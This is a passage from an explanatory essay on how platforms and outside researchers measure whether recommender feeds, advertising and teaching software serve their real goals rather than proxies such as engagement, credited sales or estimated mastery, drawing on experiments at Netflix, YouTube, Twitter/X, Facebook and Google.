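The Netflix holdout shows that usage and judgement can diverge. Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and "thumbs" ratings as proxies for long-term retention. Over the 60 days, the updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. The number of titles with a positive rating rose by 0.57%, but fell as a share of titles played. The share of titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, also fell.

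Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked a little less, which would lower the average without making anyone's old choices worse. In further analysis, they could not establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches. Viewers may well be better off, since they found more titles that they liked. A test can't determine whether the goal should be more good viewing or a higher proportion of it, and whether the updates were an improvement depends partly on that choice.

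### Putting survey answers into the ranking

Some platforms use people's stated judgements directly. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, said in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

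The 5.4% rise in high ratings from Meta's similar model for Reels can't be compared directly with the gains of fractions of a percent in Pinterest's tests, because the two measure different things. YouTube keeps some answers out of training and uses them to check how accurately its model predicts star ratings. This check doesn't show whether a video with five stars was a good use of the viewer's time.

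A platform could check this by asking users a question whose answers it never uses in training, such as whether they were glad of the time they spent on the feed last week, and comparing a holdout group's answers with everyone else's. By the earlier calculation, 1,600 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

### Effects that tests on individual users miss

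Platform experiments compare groups of users, so they leave out people who never use the platform. If a feed spreads a rumour about a school, the operator can measure how long viewers watched but has no record of what happened to the pupils. To detect such harm, the operator needs outside data, such as complaints or surveys of the general public, and a way to link changes in those data to changes in the feed.

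A test on individual users can also miss what happens when everyone receives a change. Suppose a new ranking model improves each viewer's experience by 1 point by matching videos to viewers better. It also rewards sensational videos, so once it launches to everyone, publishers make more of them and everyone's experience falls by 3 points, which leaves viewers with the new model 2 points worse off than before. A test on 1% of users before launch shows a gain of 1 point because publishers have not yet reacted. After launch, a comparison with a holdout group kept on the old model still shows a gain of 1 point because the same worse videos reach both groups.

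The platform could find the loss by launching the change in only some regions, so that publishers in different regions face different incentives. This works only where publishers mainly serve one region. It also reduces statistical power, since 50 regions provide far less independent information than 50 million people. Publishers' responses to ranking changes are probably a smaller problem for Netflix than for a short-video feed, because a studio takes much longer to respond than someone making videos on a phone.

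Slow changes in users are hard to measure even with a holdout. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier studies often used surrogates to predict the long-term effects of short treatments, such as a training course. A recommender acts on its users every day, and two years of exposure may have quite a different effect from the lasting effect of two weeks. Google designed its long-term advertising experiments to detect slow changes in how readily people click on ads.

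Netflix's 60-day holdout is too short to show how a feed changes someone's habits over several years. Aridor and colleagues found that the effects on engagement stayed stable or grew during the holdout, but Netflix kept updating the recommender, so growth could come from new features as well as from changes in viewers. Both groups had also used personalised recommendations before the holdout began, so the results measure the effect of two months of improvements rather than the effect of having such a system at all.

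## Outside experiments on whether engagement ranking gives users what they want

A model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan shows how clicks and retention can both look healthy while users get less out of a feed. Each user in the model has a reflective self, which decides whether to start a session, and an impulsive self, which decides how long it lasts. Shirali (2025) generalises the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* and notes that the original gives the user the same chance of stopping after every item.

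Suppose the reflective self values each item at 1 and the time it takes at 0.7. If the user has a 20% chance of stopping after each item, an average session contains five items and leaves the user 1.5 better off. The operator then switches to more tempting items that are worth 0.75 each but cut the chance of stopping to 5%. Engagement quadruples to an average of 20 items per session, while the user's gain falls by a third, to 1.

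The operator could not see the loss in its logs. The user still opens the app, because a session worth 1 is better than none. A feed of 20 items worth 1 each would produce the same logs and leave the user better off by 6. If the items' value fell below 0.7, the reflective self would stop opening the app, so the operator can learn more from visits than from viewing time. But visits would drop only once the feed had become worse for the user than not using the app at all.

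Users can try to steer a feed by ignoring tempting content, and Shirali calculates how often they must do so. In the example, the algorithm gets 20 items of viewing when the user accepts tempting content and five when the user accepts the more valuable kind. The user therefore has to refuse tempting content more than three quarters of the time before the algorithm switches to something else. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Steering is harder when many other users like the tempting content, because the algorithm starts from data about all users.

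Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they plan far enough ahead, and that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, reduces how far ahead they need to plan. The proof assumes the algorithm has already learned how users behave. The result is a good argument for giving users an easy way to reject content, but it doesn't measure how hard any real feed is to steer.

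Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to change other people's feeds. The sample is small, but the result suggests that operators can't treat every click as evidence of what the user likes.

### What users said about Twitter's ranking

Researchers can only find out whether engagement ranking serves the reflective self by asking people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random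 order. This chronological feed reflects the user's choice of accounts without any ranking by predicted engagement.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

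The survey also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological ones overall, but rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a reader would prefer a random ranked political tweet to a random chronological one about 45% of the time.

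Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed. For politics, what people spend time on therefore seems to differ from what they say they want, as in the two-selves model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Twitter measured time on the whole feed, not on political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from that side. A ranking that gives people what they ask for may therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

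When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A real platform could choose from far more, so it might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

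The weights a ranking gives to different kinds of engagement may explain part of the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 US users, such as caring, tradition or personal freedom, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

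Likes and reposts matched people's values quite well, but the correlation for replies was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. People often reply because they disagree. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who reply to posts they disagree with may be shown more of them. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

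### Changing what people see

An audit like Milli and colleagues' measures reactions moments after reading. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, looked for longer-lasting effects. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, including support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more for others for a week, in two experiments with separate control groups.

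Seeing 91% fewer flagged posts made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while seeing 23% more made them about 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. People who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger while using the feed 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the final survey. *Science* published a revised version of the study in November 2025.

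Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect is probably small. But people liked 4.15% of posts in the group with fewer hostile posts, about a sixth less than the 4.96% in the control group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this difference is real. If it is, it would matter commercially, so a platform might want stronger evidence.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They gave 9,386 desktop users either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

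- one moved constructive posts up
- one did the same and also moved insults and outrage down
- one added posts that challenge political stereotypes
- one replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- one added articles from 95 credible news sources

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. The combined index of polarisation, one of ten main outcomes, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if the alternatives had no effect. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes the finding more credible.

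People with the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. Moving constructive posts up and hostile posts down reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's experience. An operator whose goals include a less hostile society may have to accept a feed that users enjoy a little less, but how much less depends on the feed's design.

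Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues infer that some platforms could reduce polarisation without losing engagement. The increase on X doesn't show that its users were better off, because under the two-selves model people can spend more time on a platform without benefiting from it.

Earlier experiments had found much less. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta during the 2020 US election, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In results published in 2023, the switch greatly changed the political content users saw and lowered engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

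For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Those assigned to the ranked feed were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

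Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political views, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off changed polarisation or well-being.

People on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still follow these accounts and see their posts. People who had just switched to the ranked feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. This may not be the whole explanation, because people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

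A holdout that switches the ranking off for long-standing users may therefore show little change. To measure the full effect, a platform would need to start with people who have not yet used the ranking.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Time on the changed feed | Comparison | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 | None | Ranked and chronological tweets | 0.17 standard deviations worse towards the other side, just after reading ranked tweets |
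| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | One week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other side |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Ranked or chronological feed | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between own and other side 1.5 degrees narrower |

The results disagree partly because researchers waited different lengths of time before asking people how they felt. A tweet can make someone dislike the other party for a few minutes without changing how they feel about it a month later. Anger faded in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with this explanation.

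The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely alone, whereas switching between the ranked and chronological feeds changes the whole mix of posts. On X, the ranked feed contained more entertainment and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, but less than half as many posts from news organisations. These changes may have opposite effects on polarisation, so a null result from switching feeds doesn't mean that hostile posts are harmless.

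Differences between platforms and participants matter too. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking favoured conservative content in 2023, and they warn that the effects may depend on the platform, its owner and the period. Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because less than 5% of their feeds was political, so the average user would probably respond less than the participants did.

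Longer experiments did not produce larger effects on polarisation, perhaps because targeting hostile posts for one week is a stronger intervention than making milder changes for six months. Changes in whom people follow may still take weeks to build up.

All of these studies tested changes on scattered individuals, so publishers had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because publishers would then gain from writing constructive posts. That is plausible, but publishers might also learn to write equally divisive posts that score as constructive. No experiment has yet shown which response would dominate.

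### The case for trusting engagement

Economists have traditionally put more weight on what people do than on what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. People can say in a survey that they want fewer angry tweets without giving anything up, whereas watching a video takes time they could have spent on something else. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on survey answers.

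Several outside results support engagement ranking. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and felt 0.12 standard deviations happier after reading them, although they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Likes and reposts were a reasonable guide to people's values on X. Returning to a chronological feed did not improve well-being on X, and the prosocial feeds made people's experience slightly worse.

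The main weakness in the argument is that spending time reveals a preference only if the person considered whether the time was worth spending. People acting on impulse don't do this, and autoplay makes it easy to keep watching without deciding to.

Clicks can also reflect the layout of an app as much as the reader's interests. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of internal logs from a mobile news app to compare the topics readers had selected, the articles the system recommended and the articles readers opened. Readers' selected topics predicted their clicks better than chance but covered only part of what they read most. The day's recommendation list contained the article a reader clicked in 11.29% of cases, compared with 9.13% expected by chance from the articles recommended that day. Many clicks came through headlines, search, notifications and other routes.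 Breaking news or habit can therefore lead readers to click on articles outside their stated interests, even if the ranking works well.

On this evidence, likes and reposts are a fairly good proxy for much of what people want from a feed, but engagement as a whole is a poor proxy for what they want from political content. Survey answers correct some of engagement's errors but introduce a bias towards the reader's own political side. Platforms that combine the two should probably vary the mix by subject and give replies less weight.

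### How much outsiders can monitor

Outsiders can detect only relatively large effects. Piccardi and colleagues' test of fewer hostile posts had about 360 people in each group. By the two-group rule that platforms use to plan experiments, a simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Netflix can detect effects about a hundred times smaller on metrics it logs for everyone.

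Outsiders can use smaller samples if they survey the same people before and after the experiment. A simple comparison would need about 22,000 people per group to detect the 0.027 fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues report. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce the number needed to about 4,200 per group. However, some people drop out between surveys. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although they found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

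Money also limits the size of these experiments. Piccardi and colleagues paid each person $20 for finishing, or about $25,000 in total. At that rate, 10 million participants would cost $200 million. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which invited researchers to submit algorithms, put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per algorithm, before any engineering (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). In a lecture about the project, also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026) adds the work of building content filters and coordinating many institutions.

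The call for entries appeared in January 2024 and the results in March 2026. In those 26 months, a platform working at the rate YouTube reports for its software agents would complete about 11,000 experiments. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment ended in September 2023, and *Nature* published it in February 2026. X could have changed its ranking many times before publication, and could have changed it during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

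Outsiders also see only part of the system. Browser extensions work on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on people's own reports of which feed they had used. Working with the platform would have given them a larger sample and better records, but they would have lost their independence. EU law lets approved researchers get some platform data, which may help them observe a platform but doesn't let them change a feed.

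Automated accounts let researchers study a feed without recruiting people. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with such accounts for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, collecting more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. They found that TikTok treated accounts with Democratic and Republican viewing histories differently. This method can track what a feed shows from week to week, which surveys of real users rarely do, but it can't measure whether anyone wanted to see it.

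## Experiments on advertising: did the ads cause the sales?

Unlike people who use a feed, an advertiser can run a randomised experiment. It also has a financial reason to run one, because an ad that changes nobody's behaviour is wasted money. Its goal, profit from extra sales, is at least an amount in dollars. A large advertiser should therefore find it easier than most organisations to monitor its goal.

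### How the auction picks an ad

When someone opens Facebook, the platform holds an auction for the chance to show them an ad. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) says the winner is determined by the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad, which depends partly on how often people hide it. Facebook multiplies the bid by the probability and then adjusts for quality. The winner pays the minimum it needed to win.

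Suppose a shoe shop bids $40 for a purchase and the viewer has a 1% chance of buying. The bid is worth 40 cents, and a quality adjustment of 5 cents brings it to 45. A hotel bids $60 for a booking, and the viewer has a 0.6% chance of making one. That bid is worth 36 cents, and an adjustment of 4 cents brings it to 40. The shoe shop wins and pays 35 cents, because that amount plus its 5-cent adjustment equals the hotel's total.

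Many advertisers let software set their bids. They give the platform a budget and a target, such as an average cost of $40 per purchase, and the software adjusts each bid to get as many purchases as it can within the budget and at the target cost. The software counts the purchases that the platform credits to the ad, usually because the buyer saw or clicked the ad within a set period before buying.

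The shoe shop could advertise to people who have already filled an online basket or to people who have never visited the shop:

| Audience | Buy without the ad | Buy after seeing the ad | Credited sales per 1,000 people | Extra sales per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full basket | 10% | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| New to the shop | 1% | 2% | 20 | 10 |

At $40 a purchase, a person with a full basket is worth $4 in the auction and a newcomer 80 cents. If showing an ad once costs 20 cents, a credited sale costs $2 among people with full baskets and $10 among newcomers, so the bidding software spends as much as it can on people who were going to buy anyway. These predictions are already correct, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse by finding imminent buyers more reliably.

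### Credited sales and caused sales

The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested eBay's search advertising in 2012 and published the results in 2015. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, it regained 99.5% of the lost clicks through free search results. The company then switched off its other search ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States. A conventional analysis of spending and sales, with controls for region and time, had given an estimated return of more than 1,600%. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. New and infrequent customers bought more because of the ads, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers, who bought just as much without the ads.

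Facebook's lift tests randomise people instead of regions. The platform assigns each person in the advertiser's target audience to a test group, who may see the ad, or a control group, who never do. The ad still enters auctions for the control group, but if it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up, which the person would have seen without the campaign. Showing the control group a charity's ad would be simpler, but the delivery software would choose different kinds of people to see it, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

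Not everyone in the test group sees the ad, so Facebook divides the difference in purchase rates between the test and control groups by the share of the test group that did. If the test group's purchase rate is 0.0385 percentage points higher and 77% of its members saw the ad, the ad raised the rate among those who saw it by 0.05 percentage points. Advertisers pay nothing extra for the test because Facebook bears the cost, which is the difference between the winning and runner-up prices in the control group's auctions.

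Most ad campaigns run without a control group, so analysts try to estimate the effect from ordinary records. In a 2019 study, Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and colleagues compared such estimates with the results of 15 randomised tests at Facebook. In half of the tests, the estimated effects on purchases were wrong by a factor of about three.

Gordon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 663 tests from late 2019 and early 2020. The median test lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of what the user would do. They ignored the control groups and compared people in each test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, using two methods to adjust for differences between them. Propensity matching compares people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. Double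 machine learning predicts both exposure and purchases from the user's characteristics, and estimates the ad's effect from the variation those predictions don't explain.

| Outcome | Median lift in randomised tests | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
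| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that of every 105 buyers who saw the ad, 100 would have bought anyway. If a campaign needs a 10% lift to break even, an advertiser relying on the better of the two methods would typically conclude that a loss-making campaign was profitable.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the state of each auction, which platforms don't usually record because there are too many auctions. Facebook alone probably runs billions a day. Advertisers and outside measurement firms have even less information. The errors were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, as the shoe shop example would suggest. Moakler worked at Meta, and the conclusion favours a test that Meta runs, but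 it also implies that the usual figures overstate the effect of Meta's ads. The sample contains only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to run a test, so the errors may be different for smaller advertisers.

### What it costs to measure a return

Randomised tests remove the bias, but their estimates can still be very imprecise. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments that large US retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo, at a total cost of $2.8 million. Although most of the experiments reached more than a million people, the median 95% confidence interval for the return on the advertising was about 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 25% could have had a true return anywhere from −25% to 75%.

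The intervals are wide because people buy rarely and spend a lot when they do. If 1% of people spend $700 each during a campaign and everyone else spends nothing, average sales are $7 per person but the standard deviation is about $70. The median retail campaign also had average sales of $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75.

An ad costs so little that it needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself. The median retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. With a 50% profit margin, it breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per person and returns 25% if it raises them by 35 cents. To detect that 25% return, the advertiser has to detect a 35-cent difference in sales per person, which have a standard deviation of $75. A test with 2 million people split evenly would usually detect it, because the effect would be 3.3 times its standard error. A test with 200,000 people would miss it 74%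 of the time.

An advertiser also wants to know whether the campaign made money, which requires detecting much smaller differences than finding out whether the ads had any effect. The table takes the median retail campaign and applies the rule that platforms use to plan their own tests.

| What the advertiser wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group | Cost of the ads |
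|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect | 35 cents | 735,000 | $100,000 |
| A 25% return from breaking even | 7 cents | 18 million | $2.6 million |
| A 10% return from breaking even | 2.8 cents | 115 million | $16 million |

The last test would need most of the adults in the United States. Lewis and Rao reach the same conclusion from the individual campaigns. Only three of the 25 experiments were precise enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the most precise experiment would have had to be seven times larger, the median retail experiment 61 times and the median experiment for a financial firm 1,241 times. Returns are harder to measure for financial firms because a new customer is worth about $1,000 and hardly anyone opens an account in a given month.

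Monitoring the goal (the sales that ads cause) therefore takes far more data than optimising the proxy (clicks). If 1% of people click on an ad, a platform needs about 160,000 people in each group to detect a 10% increase in clicks. It takes 115 million people in each group, about 700 times as many, to detect a 10% increase in the sales that a break-even campaign causes. So a platform can use clicks to choose between thousands of ads, while an advertiser struggles to tell whether a whole campaign was worthwhile.

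The cost of the ads overstates the cost of monitoring, since the advertiser would have bought many of them anyway. The cost of the test itself is the profit lost on people in the control group whom the ads would have persuaded. Advertisers limit this loss by keeping the control group small, and the median Facebook test put 10% of people in the control group. If a test of that size cost 14 cents per person and sales varied as much as in the median Yahoo campaign, the interval for the return would be about 130 points wide. An even split would narrow it to 77 points but would withhold the ads from five times as many people.

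Spending more on each person also helps, because a larger effect is easier to detect. One retailer raised its spending from 11 to 39 cents per person between two campaigns, and the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 to 15 points, although its sales were also less variable the second time. But people who see an ad ten times may respond differently from those who see it three times, so a precise result for an intense campaign may not apply to a normal one.

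These results come from large, established firms between 2007 and 2011. Lewis and Rao say their findings may not apply to a new company with few existing sales, which faces much less noise. For established firms, the economics are much the same today. Bigger platforms make larger tests possible, but the effect an ad must have to pay for itself is still tiny compared with the variation in what people spend.

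Weak feedback also lets mistakes persist. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which would be surprising if they could all see what it earned. In Gürtler's model of incentive pay, a firm should use weak incentives when its performance measure is extremely noisy. Advertisers who can't measure the sales their ads cause often do the opposite, and let software optimise strongly for the sales credited to those ads.

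### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

Google instead wanted to know whether showing more search ads, or worse ones, taught people to stop looking at them, a habit known as ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured it.

Running an ordinary experiment for longer is not enough to measure how ads change people's habits. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in clicks combines this slow change with the direct effect of having more ads on the page. The direct effect is much larger and varies with the season and with other updates, so it can easily hide the change in habits.

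Google's solution was to show both groups identical ads at the end of the three months, in what Hohnhold and colleagues call a post-period. Any remaining difference in how readily the groups click must then come from what they saw before. The drawback is that Google can measure this difference only after the experiment is over.

To track the change over time, the researchers added a new group each day, made up of people who had almost always seen the normal number of ads and saw the larger number for that day only. They compared this group with people who had seen the larger number throughout. Both groups saw the same kind of page on the same day, so the difference measured the effect of past exposure. In ten such comparisons, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

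A short test can get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose extra ads immediately raise clicks by 5% but gradually make people less ready to click. This readiness eventually falls by 8%, with a sixtieth of the remaining decline occurring each day. On day 14, clicks are still up by 3.3%, so a two-week test would favour a launch. The gain disappears around day 54, and in the long run clicks are down by 3.4%. Google's real figures differ, but Hohnhold and colleagues describe the same reversal. They call the idea that "more ads equals more money" misguided in the long run, even where short tests support it.

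Because of these results, Google changed its auction ranking in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and the researchers report that this benefited both users and the business. Their longer paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the changes in people's habits to the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, as measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

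Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in a browser, which weakens the method because people delete them. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn from experience at Microsoft that unstable cookies, and differences in who remains at the end, can distort long experiments. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that ad quality predicted the learned effects well, which would be unlikely if faulty cookies had produced them. This reasonably supports the direction of the effect, but is weaker support for its exact size.

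Google also used the studies to build a surrogate metric for long-term effects, then optimised its ads system for that metric. The metric is based on a small number of studies and could not easily predict the effects of changes to the page's design.

Google is the clearest example in advertising of an organisation that funded slow measurements and gave up short-term revenue because of the results. It also stood to gain, since a user who ignores ads costs it money for years. The experiments measured people's clicks, and Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments of this kind can't capture effects on advertisers. Google therefore protected the long-term value of clicks to itself without learning how many sales those clicks caused.

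Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the ads that 1,810 Facebook users saw. Hiding 82% of the ads raised the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%, so a platform whose users tolerate ads may have little to gain from showing fewer. Replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks on ads and also reduced long-run engagement, which suggests that people prefer ads that suit them. Targeting can therefore benefit viewers even when some of the ads go to people who would have bought anyway.

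### Who runs the tests

Platforms also offer advertisers A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad without a control group. These are easy to misread because the delivery software looks for the best audience for each version. If it shows a discount ad for shoes to bargain hunters and a marathon-themed one to runners, the discount ad may win because bargain hunters buy more shoes, even if both ads would do equally well with the same people.

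Burtch (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how much the audiences being compared differed in 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 lift tests. The audiences were well balanced in the lift tests but clearly differed in the A/B tests. Burtch points out that this difference is intentional, because A/B tests show advertisers how each version performs in practice, with the targeting included. An A/B test result can help an advertiser choose which ad to run next week on the same platform, but it is weak evidence of which message is more persuasive and no evidence that either ad caused a sale.

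Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by changing a campaign's settings, although Burtch found no setting that was certain to remove it. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment on how the comments under a post affect readers, in which the researchers asked the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement. This should have made the software less likely to send different versions to different people. The researchers in effect weakened the optimiser to get a cleaner measurement, which an ordinary advertiser may not want to do with its main campaign.

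In automated campaigns such as Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max, the advertiser supplies a budget, a target and some ad material, and software chooses the audience, the placement and the bids. If the platform offers lift tests, the advertiser can still use one to measure the campaign's total effect. A rise in credited sales after switching to automation is much weaker evidence that the ads caused the sales, because the software has more freedom to find people who were about to buy anyway.

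Platforms have begun to optimise for caused sales as well. In 2025 Meta introduced an optional setting called incremental attribution, which directs ads using a model's predictions of which purchases they will cause. These predictions are a better proxy than credited sales, but they are still a proxy, because nobody can observe whether a particular person would have bought without the ad. The model has to learn from differences between groups, which are as noisy as those Lewis and Rao studied. Meta can pool thousands of lift tests, which no single advertiser can do, so its predictions may well be useful, but advertisers would still need separate lift tests to check them.

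Facebook sells the ads and also runs these experiments on them. It assigns people to groups, matches purchases to them and reports the result. In November 2020 it disclosed that a bug had given advertisers incorrect results from its experiments for about a year. Advertisers could not easily have found the bug themselves, though it is not evidence of bad faith. A firm that wants an independent answer can switch off its ads in some regions and track sales in its own records, as eBay did. Regional tests are less precise and are practical mainly for large advertisers.

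Even free and public evidence doesn't always change what advertisers do. Rao and Simonov looked at how other firms reacted to the eBay results. About 11% of firms in eBay's position, with no competitors advertising on searches for their name, stopped buying ads on those searches. Firms did not start varying their advertising in ways that resembled experiments. Although 72% had at some point changed their spending sharply enough to estimate its effect, firms whose ads worked well were no more likely to keep advertising than firms whose ads didn't. Rao and Simonov suggest a conflict of interest as an explanation, since the marketing manager who would have to order the test may lose part of the department's budget if the ads turn out not to work.

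## Teaching software: does estimated mastery mean learning?

A school can test whether its pupils have learned something much more easily than an advertiser can check whether an ad caused a sale. From day to day, though, teaching software relies on its own estimate of whether a pupil has mastered a skill.

### How the software estimates mastery

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the best-known method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, in 1994. Tutoring products still use it, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). The method assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, sets out the four probabilities it needs for each skill:

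- the prior: the chance that a pupil knows the skill before practising it
- the learning rate, T: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill learns it from one practice question
- the slip rate, S: the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly
- the guess rate, G: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly

The software starts with the prior as its estimate, P, that the pupil knows the skill. After each answer it uses Bayes' rule to calculate a revised estimate, Q:

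- after a correct answer: Q = P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G]
- after a wrong answer: Q = PS / [PS + (1 − P)(1 − G)]

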